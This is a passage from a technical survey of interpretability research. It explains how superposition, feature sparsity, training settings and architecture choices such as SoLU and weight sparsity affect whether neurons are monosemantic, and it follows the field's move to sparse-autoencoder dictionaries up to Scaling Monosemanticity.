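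A network may keep its arrangement of features even after a different one has become better. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a mathematical reason. In two dimensions, regular polygons with five, six, seven or eight corners can each be a local minimum of the loss, even when there are more features than corners and the extra features are dropped. Small changes to the weights can't improve any of these polygons, so the one that training finds depends partly on where training starts. Elhage and colleagues also saw abrupt changes during training, when single features jumped from one dimensionality to another as the loss suddenly dropped.

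Incomplete training can also make features overlap even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and one to eight features per dimension. With 20 features, each could have had its own dimension. Yet in the first run, the dimensionality measure classed 8% of features as superposed when they were active 5% of the time, and 82% when they were active 1% of the time. Those networks had not trained for long enough, since rare features give a network few examples to learn from. The theory predicts the most superposition when features are very sparse, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to rule out this error.

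### A theory of the shapes

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explained why the fractions are so regular. They studied the matrix F = WWᵀ, which records how the features' combined length is spread over the directions of the hidden space. In their example, three features form a triangle in a plane and two more form an opposite pair along a line perpendicular to it. Then

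F = diag(3/2, 3/2, 2).

The matrix stretches every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the line by 2. The plane and the line are called eigenspaces of the matrix, and the stretch factors are their eigenvalues. Each feature lies in a single eigenspace, so the feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by that eigenspace's eigenvalue. This gives 1/(3/2) = 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair.

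Their main theorem is that this must happen whenever the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions in use. The proof shows that each feature's dimensionality is at most its leverage score, and that the leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions in use. If the dimensionalities have the same total, each must equal its feature's leverage score, which is possible only if the feature lies entirely in one eigenspace. The features in each eigenspace must then spread their squared length evenly over all its directions, an arrangement called a tight frame. Triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and antiprisms are tight frames. If k features of equal length share d dimensions in this way, each has dimensionality d/k.

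To test whether the condition holds, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The total was close to the number of dimensions throughout. The fit was loosest for the sparsest features, some of which spread over several eigenspaces.

The theorem limits the possible shapes but does not always determine a single one. When there is one more feature than there are dimensions, a tight frame of equal-length features has to be a simplex, the family that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. With more features than that, several tight frames may be possible. The theorem also does not give the sparsity at which a network changes from one shape to another. Ivanov and colleagues confirmed their condition only in toy networks.

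### A gradual change in large networks

A large network can change gradually even if each feature is either stored or dropped. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width of the hidden layer. In narrow networks the features fell into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost no length, although all the features had identical statistics. As the layer became wider, features moved from the second group to the first until the network stored them all.

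The stored fraction reached 1 continuously. Guo and colleagues still call this a phase transition, because the way the loss depends on width changes at that point. Below the critical width the loss falls slowly as the layer widens, and above it the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m. They explain the critical width by comparing the costs of dropping and storing a feature. The cost of dropping it doesn't depend on the width. The cost of storing it is interference, which rises with the number of active features and falls as the layer widens. The costs balance at a width proportional to

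E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. Here that is 50 × log(200), or about 265, times a constant that depends on how much the feature values vary.

This transition marks the point at which superposition covers every feature, not the point at which it starts, because the networks stored more features than they had dimensions at every width tested. When the features had different frequencies, the network stored the rarest ones last.

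### Putting neurons in the hidden layer

None of these experiments shows when a single neuron can be read. Their hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so it has no privileged basis, and rotating all the feature directions together leaves every output unchanged. The phase diagrams therefore describe how features are stored, not what individual units respond to.

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

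h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Rotating the hidden layer now changes the output, and the entries of W show directly which features drive which neuron. The experiment used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. The results at each sparsity come from the network with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained.

| Probability that a feature is active | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
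|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 features, each on a pair of neurons |

In the second row, one of the three features that share two neurons activates both, and each of the other two features activates only one. Each neuron therefore responds to two unrelated features. In the last row, the network uses all ten possible pairs of its five neurons.

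Monosemantic neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser, and both kinds often existed in the same layer. The most important features kept their own neurons longest. Elhage and colleagues wrote that this looked a great deal like a phase change at the level of neurons, but that it was unclear how to formalise it. One obstacle is that an experimenter can vary a feature's importance and frequency, whereas a neuron has neither until training determines what it represents. In the table, the number of monosemantic neurons falls from five to three, two, one and none over roughly a tenfold range of p. Each step may be abrupt, but there is no single threshold at which the layer becomes unreadable.

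This model's designers pointed out that copying the input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the ReLU is only an obstacle. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes them positive so that the neurons operate where the ReLU has no effect. The designers therefore built another version in which the hidden ReLU is useful. Its features range from −1 to 1, and it has to output the absolute value of each. One feature needs two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

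With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when the features were active at least 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and carried the less important features, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons between these extremes had one feature with a large weight and several with small ones. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations were mixed, so such a neuron would look monosemantic if one examined only the inputs that activate it most.

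Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that higher sparsity made neurons more monosemantic, whereas in some other toy models it makes them polysemantic. They compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix, then trained a layer of ReLU neurons to recover them. The layer had more neurons than there were features, so each feature could have its own. With long enough training, neurons were mostly monosemantic when the features were rare enough. As the features became more common, polysemantic neurons replaced them, and almost no monosemantic ones remained when an average input contained about twice as many active features as there were dimensions. Too many features were then active at once to be recovered exactly from 64 numbers.

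Jermyn and colleagues looked for a sharp transition near the point where the number of active features equals the number of dimensions, but found none. The monosemantic neurons became fewer and weaker while the polysemantic ones became more numerous and stronger. The two results are compatible because the networks are limited in different ways. The model with five neurons has too few neurons for its features, and sparsity lets the features share neurons with little interference. The model with 64 input dimensions has plenty of neurons, but its input is already compressed, and sparsity allows the features to be separated. Knowing how sparse the features are is therefore not enough to predict whether a neuron is readable.

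### What the toy setting assumes

The main experiments rest on several assumptions that a real network may not meet:

- The features are known in advance, and each one is a single number with a single direction.
- Each feature is active independently of the others, and all are equally sparse.
- The network has to reproduce every feature, and the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors. A language model instead has to predict the next token, and its features matter only as far as they help with that.
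- The decoder is one matrix and one ReLU, and the matrix is the same one that stored the features.
- The supply of training data is unlimited.

The results change when features are not independent. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always appeared together, the network placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, it merged them and stored only their sum. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions. Which pairs of features share a dimension in a real network may therefore depend heavily on which features tend to occur together.

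Elhage and colleagues described the geometry as possibly "too elegant to be true" and partly a quirk of the toy model, but they expected superposition itself, and the mixture of readable and unreadable neurons, to appear in real networks. As evidence, they noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and probably rarer. That fits the model, but they had not measured how sparse those features were, and features could also come to share neurons by accident during training. Researchers did not directly test for a threshold in larger networks until 2025 and 2026.

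*Toy Models of Superposition* also presents the phase change as a practical reason for optimism. If superposition faded gradually, it might be impossible to remove completely, whereas a sharp boundary would mean that every network has some regime without it. Adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations put the toy models in that regime but raised their loss. According to the paper, the increase would probably be large for a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because such a model stores many rare features.

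## 2022 to 2026: other conditions that decide whether a neuron is monosemantic

Two networks can learn the same task and reach the same loss, yet differ greatly in how many of their neurons respond to only one feature. Which neurons we can read therefore depends on the number of neurons, the random starting weights, the learning rate and the activation function, as well as on how rare and important the features are. Most of the evidence comes from toy models, but researchers have also redesigned language models to test whether that makes their neurons easier to read.

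### Dividing the dimensions among features

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer as dividing its fixed number of dimensions among the features it stores. A feature's share is its capacity, the same quantity that *Toy Models of Superposition* calls dimensionality.

In the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't lower the loss. Every feature with a fractional share must therefore have the same marginal gain, meaning the fall in loss from a little extra capacity. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal gain is below this common level even when it has none, and a whole dimension if its marginal gain stays above that level until the dimension is full.

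Whether any feature gets a fractional share of capacity depends on how the marginal gain changes as the share grows. If the marginal gain falls, it is better to spread capacity over many features. If it rises, it is better to represent one feature fully than two partially, so every share is 0 or 1.

The researchers built a toy model in which they could calculate the returns. The network has to output the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

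(k − 1) Σᵢ(|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

As in the formula for the linear network, the first sum penalises poor storage and the second penalises interference. Here k is the kurtosis, which in this case is the average value of x⁴. It is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from it, so sparser features have higher kurtosis. When k is large, the first sum dominates and the network can tolerate more interference. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero, then k = 1.8/p.

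Once each feature direction has its best length, the marginal gain at capacity C works out as

2[(k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)C)]².

For a feature of importance 1, this gives the following values.

| Probability of being active | Kurtosis | Marginal gain at C = 0 | Marginal gain at C = 1 | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | increasing |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | constant |
| 0.1 | 18 | 144.5 | 2 | diminishing |

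Features can share dimensions only when the kurtosis is above 3. Below that, the network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and drops the rest.

With six features, three neurons and p = 0.1, each feature gets half a dimension if all are equally important. According to the formulas, one feature gets a whole dimension once it is about 2.1 times as important as the others, and nothing once it is less than 0.18 times as important. Between those points, its share changes smoothly. At p = 0.6, the same feature switches straight from nothing to a whole dimension as its importance passes that of the others. So a single model can change abruptly at one level of sparsity and gradually at another. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulations with ReLU and with GeLU, a smoother activation function that many transformers use.

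Two layers with identical capacities can still have quite different neurons. In the compression model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, features often form opposite pairs, with each feature taking up half a dimension. If a pair lies along a neuron's axis, that neuron responds to only those two features. In the squaring model, all the features with fractional capacities belong to one large group, so most neurons respond to many of them however we rotate the layer.

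Even a capacity of 1 doesn't guarantee that a feature has its own neuron, because rotation leaves capacity unchanged. In the squaring model, nothing favours the neuron axes, since the output depends only on the length of the activation vector.

### Accidental sharing when neurons are plentiful

Competition for dimensions can't explain a mixed neuron in a layer with room to spare. Lecomte and colleagues proposed another origin in *Incidental polysemanticity*. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature happens to have a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the rest. With m neurons, the chance that two given features have the same strongest neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of these collisions is

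n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 4,950/1,000, or about five collisions, even though there are ten neurons for every feature.

Training could still separate the colliding features. To find out when it does, the researchers used a network like the compression model, without biases and with only one feature active at a time. They also added L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

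The penalty pulls all of a feature's weights towards zero with the same strength, while the benefit of representing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Suppose the upward push is 0.1 times the weight and the downward pull is 0.01. A weight of 0.3 gains 0.03 and loses 0.01, so it grows. A weight of 0.05 gains 0.005 and loses 0.01, so it shrinks. The size below which weights shrink rises as training continues, until only one weight is left. It usually belongs to the neuron that had the strongest connection to the feature at the start.

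If two features share a winning neuron and their weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false positive reading of the other. Training then pushes both weights down until at least one feature loses its place on the neuron. If the signs differ, the ReLU at the output removes the false readings, so training doesn't separate the features. About half of all collisions involve opposite signs, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) mixed neurons, or 2.5 in the example. Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 mixed neurons in the smallest network and 4 in the largest, and the results matched the formula fairly closely.

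Two features that share a neuron in this way have an overlap of −1, the largest possible magnitude, even though hundreds of other neurons may be unused. A large overlap therefore doesn't prove that a layer has no unused neurons left.

The penalty also gives this model's hidden layer its privileged basis. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledged that modern networks seldom use such a penalty. These networks usually get their privileged basis from activation functions. According to Shi and colleagues, noise can also preserve collisions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, the workshop version of Lecomte and colleagues' research, presents accidental sharing as an addition to the usual explanation, since both can occur in the same network.

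The model's training data may make accidental sharing look more durable than it is. Two features on one neuron interfere only when both are active, which never happens in this data. One reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were independently active often enough. The authors replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but they agreed that someone should vary the frequency and measure the effect.

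Adding neurons is an inefficient way to stop features from sharing them. With 100 features, 100 neurons are enough to give each feature its own dimension, but even with 10,000 neurons we should expect an average of half a collision (a pair of features sharing a neuron). Lecomte and colleagues suggested instead replacing a mixed neuron with two copies, halving their outgoing weights so that the network's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. Each copy might then specialise in one of the features.

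### Different solutions with the same loss

Training settings can matter as much as the random start. Jermyn and colleagues trained toy networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. They gave one set of networks 1,024 neurons each and varied only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The final losses were indistinguishable, but higher learning rates produced far more monosemantic neurons. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic only if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they activated each feature alone. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

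The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias filters out weak interference. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.3 outputs 0 when interference produces an input of 0.2, but still outputs 0.7 when its feature produces an input of 1.

Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started the biases at around −1, low enough to keep every neuron inactive. Inactive neurons can't learn, so they let the biases drift towards zero until the neurons began to respond, and stopped the drift halfway through training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same losses as before. Each still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together these neurons computed a rough linear reconstruction of the features.

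The more readable networks, which started with negative biases, had slightly higher losses than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, and lower losses with more than 512. The researchers tentatively concluded that giving each feature its own neuron suits this task when there are enough neurons, and that networks mix features within neurons when there are too few. On a harder task, where the networks had to output absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had lower losses. Finding them reliably required a higher learning rate or a slower drift in addition to a negative starting bias.

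The amount of training data can also change which arrangement is best. The experiments in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* used six features and two dimensions, with one feature active at a time. The network can store five features as a pentagon and drop the sixth, or store all six as a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048 compared with 0.069, but it needs more parameters to have particular values. The local learning coefficient, which measures this kind of complexity, is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. The hexagon has to fix three extra parameters, two for the sixth direction and one for its bias, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient.

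Bayesian learning doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. With n training examples, it favours the arrangement with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the loss, λ is the local learning coefficient and c is roughly constant. The first term grows faster than the second, so loss matters more, relative to complexity, as the data increase. The theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled weights according to their Bayesian probabilities, the switch appeared between 600 and 700.

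Ordinary training doesn't necessarily make the same switch. Some runs went from a four-sided arrangement to the pentagon, but the researchers never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon. Like the other experiments without a privileged basis, this one is about how a network stores features and doesn't show which neurons are mixed.

Mathematicians have a general theory of sudden changes like these, called catastrophe theory. It describes how a system at rest can jump to a different state when the conditions around it change smoothly. A standard example is a system that settles at a low point of the curve

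E(w) = w⁴/4 − aw²/2 − bw.

When a = 3 and b = 0, the curve has two low points. As b rises, the left one becomes shallower, and at b = 2 it disappears, so a system resting there jumps from w = −1 to w = 2. If b then falls again, the system stays on the right until b reaches −2. When a is negative, there is only one low point, and it moves smoothly as b changes. Toy models of superposition have also shown sudden switches, networks stuck in the worse arrangement, and gradual change.

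In a 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, Ashour applied catastrophe theory and statistical mechanics to polysemantic neurons in toy models. The abstract mentions architectural, statistical and learning strategies for reducing or exploiting polysemanticity, but gives no threshold or effect size. For now, the work adds a mathematical framework to the evidence from toy models, rather than a prediction that someone could test in a language model.

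### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons readable by changing the transformer itself. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying a layer's activations by these fractions leaves a feature concentrated on one neuron almost unchanged, but removes most of the strength of a feature spread over many neurons. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

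With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, recovered the lost performance. Models with 1 to 64 layers then performed like ordinary transformers whose size was within 5% of their own.

To measure readability, some of the paper's authors judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages in which it fired strongly and had one or two minutes to find a single rule or category that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

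In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons with a quick explanation rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which had about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank, but suggested that larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts that people can't recognise in two minutes. In a 16-layer model, the extra LayerNorm without SoLU gave about half of the improvement, so SoLU was not responsible for all of it.

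The LayerNorm may also have allowed superposition to return. SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but the LayerNorm can scale it back up if no concentrated feature is active. Later layers could then use the feature, but the evaluators, who inspected neurons before the LayerNorm, would hardly have seen it. SoLU may therefore make some features easier to read while hiding others. The researchers took the loss of performance without the LayerNorm, and the signs of hidden features with it, as moderate evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

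Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the test, after further experiments suggested that a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones, particularly in models designed to make the strong ones clean. The rise from 35% to 60% is good evidence that design affects what people see in a neuron's top examples, but much weaker evidence that the neurons had become monosemantic.

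### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted how many weights could be nonzero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

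How a network is made sparse matters. When Jermyn and colleagues gave their toy networks a fixed random pattern of missing connections, the loss rose sharply. Gao and colleagues instead determined the pattern during training. They started with all the weights and, after every training step, set all but the largest in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept.

The researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it when everything else was replaced with its average activation. They measured how hard a circuit was to interpret mainly by counting its connections. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those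 in dense models, where almost every weight is nonzero.

The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes (neurons or other individual channels) and 9 connections. One neuron responded to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head used the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The second neuron is monosemantic if "type of quotation mark" is a single feature, but if the two marks are separate features, it has the same structure as one of Lecomte's accidental pairs.

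Some circuits were clear enough for researchers to predict a model's mistakes. One model computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a neuron, because the explanation predicted behaviour that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

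Some nodes in the quotation circuit were monosemantic, with the same meaning across the whole training distribution, but others were not. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each.

Setting more of a model's weights to zero made its circuits smaller but, for a given total number of weights, reduced its ability. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and interpretability, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They did not expect this kind of sparse model ever to match the efficiency of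 dense ones, though they thought combining it with mixture-of-experts designs might help.

A circuit for one task doesn't fully explain a weight, because the same weight may do something different in another circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time, without starting from a task. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. The benefit of sparse training therefore extends beyond the few tasks Gao and colleagues chose, at least in small models.

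The conditions interact, so each effect in the table holds only for the setting in which researchers found it.

| Condition | Effect on features and neurons | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is more important than the others | It is more likely to get a whole dimension | Exact solution of a toy model, with simulations |
| Features are sparser and neurons are scarce | More features share dimensions and neurons | Exact solution and toy simulations |
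| Features are sparser, neurons are plentiful and the input is compressed | More neurons are monosemantic, given enough training | Toy simulations |
| The layer has more neurons | Accidental collisions are rarer, and more neurons are monosemantic | Probability calculation and toy simulations |
| Training penalises hidden activations | Features settle on single neurons, but some accidental pairs persist | Partial theory and toy simulations |
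| The learning rate is higher, or biases start negative | More neurons are monosemantic, often at the same loss | Toy simulations with 512 features |
| There is more training data | Bayesian learning favours storing more features; the effect on single neurons is unknown | Theory and sampling with six features in two dimensions |
| SoLU replaces the usual activation function | More neurons have a quick explanation, but other features may be hidden | Blinded human judgements of 600 neurons in language models |
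| Almost all weights are zero | Circuits are much smaller, at a large cost in computation | Pruning on 20 tasks, three circuits interpreted by hand, and tests of single weights, all in small language models |

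## 2023 to 2024: language-model neurons look unreadable and dictionaries replace them

Redesigning a network doesn't help explain a model that already exists, so researchers in three 2023 projects also measured how readable the neurons in ordinary language models were. They found some clear neurons among many that seemed to have no single meaning, and much of the field concluded that neurons were the wrong units to read. Cammarata later said that networks had looked like tangled knots, and that the way to study one was to train a second network that approximated its untangled form.

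### Searching for the neurons that carry a feature

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* started with features and searched for the neurons that carried them. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To look for a French neuron, for example, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over each passage in a multilingual set and trained a probe to pick out the French passages. Because a probe that can use every neuron in a layer doesn't show which ones carry the feature, they used k-sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information.

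Finding the best set of neurons is hard because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The researchers shortlisted neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. They then trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. They tested more than 100 features in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

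In the early layers, many features shared neurons. The researchers probed for 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of its separate words. They found many neurons that responded to a compound but not to either of its words when paired with a different word. Across a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

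Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security" and on many other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase. Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so these features never interfere by being active together.

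This is better evidence of superposition than the car circuit in *Zoom In*, because it shows that a simple decoder can recover a feature from mixed neurons. But the researchers did the adding themselves, so we don't know whether a later layer does the same. They also warned that a feature may need several neurons even without superposition. For example, a model could represent living female footballers with three monosemantic neurons, for "living", "female" and "football".

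The middle layers contained neurons that each seemed to have one meaning. The researchers had guessed that a passage's general context would get its own neuron, because it matters to so many predictions that avoiding interference justifies using a whole neuron. They found neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent documents. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the same test raised the loss by only 0.2%. The researchers did not claim to have proved that any neuron was monosemantic, since a search through billions of tokens could still miss a rare second stimulus.

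### Asking GPT-4 to explain every neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, attempted all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 did the reading, in a procedure that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes in three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees five excerpts of 64 tokens that activate the neuron strongly, and writes a short explanation.
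2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

An invented example shows how mixing lowers the score. A neuron fires equally strongly on four tokens out of ten, two of them French and two of them numbers. The explanation "French words" predicts the French tokens but misses the numbers, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.61.

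Just over 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, later said about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

These figures depend on the explainer as well as the neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and more capable explainers achieved higher average scores. A neuron could also stand for a single concept that people have no word for. A good score did not guarantee a good explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all the text that matched their explanations and only on that text, and found high error rates even for the most confident explanations.

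### Why one active neuron can still be mixed

Before turning to dictionaries, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) tried to train language models without superposition. Even in models where only one neuron was active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature predicts a different next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, as is usual for language models.

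- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. This adds another cause of mixed neurons to Chan's list. It is not superposition, because no decoder could tell A from B afterwards. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic.

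### How a sparse autoencoder works

The same researchers then left the model alone and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. Their model was a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. For each activation vector x from that layer, the SAE does the following:

1. It subtracts a learned bias b_d from x.
2. It encodes the result as a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), most of which should be zero.
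3. It rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1, and the columns together make up the dictionary.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average of

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or large entries in f. Each entry of f, with its direction, is a dictionary feature. It may or may not match a feature the network itself represents.

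Suppose x = (1, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The SAE could rebuild x exactly with the first two directions, at values of 1 and 1, or with the third direction alone, at a value of 1.41. If λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.14, so using the single direction gives the lower loss. The penalty also makes the SAE's value slightly too low. If the true value is a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2, which is 1.36 here.

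This preference is helpful if (1, 1) represents one feature, but misleading if the network combined two. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features for the word "the", each for a different context, such as physics or mathematics. They suspected that the model partly worked that way, but acknowledged that the penalty might have produced a single feature for "the in physics" where the model simply combined "the" and "physics".

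The researcher has to choose λ and the number of dictionary features. A larger λ makes fewer features active on each input but worsens the reconstruction. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and found no single measure that identified the best one. They relied on inspection, reconstruction error, how often features fired, and toy problems with known answers.

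Larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three base64 features: one responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. The researchers doubted whether there was a correct number of features.

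### A median score of zero

Most of the analysis used the dictionary with 4,096 features. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored features and neurons out of 14 without knowing which were which. The score combined confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely. To avoid the weakness of the SoLU study, the researchers used examples spread evenly from weak to strong activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12.

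One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Forcing the feature to a high value made the model write Arabic script. No neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the one whose activations matched most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the work on another one-layer model, found that 92% of the dictionary features had directions spread over more than ten neurons.

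The features were easier to read than the neurons, but it took 4,096 of them to explain 512 neurons. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions also lost 21% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

The gap between 0 and 12 is too large for one rater's judgement to explain, but it was measured in a single layer of a tiny model. That model had compressed what it learned from 100 billion tokens into 512 neurons, so it may have had unusually little room for monosemantic ones. The score became a standard reason to distrust neurons in general, although later measurements of much larger models were far more favourable.

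### Dictionaries for a production model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 35% of the features in the 4-million-feature SAE and 65% of those in the 34-million-feature SAE never fired.

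The researchers chose the dictionary sizes and the length of training by measuring how the SAE's loss fell as they used more computation. They treated this loss as an imperfect proxy for readability, which they could not measure directly at that scale.

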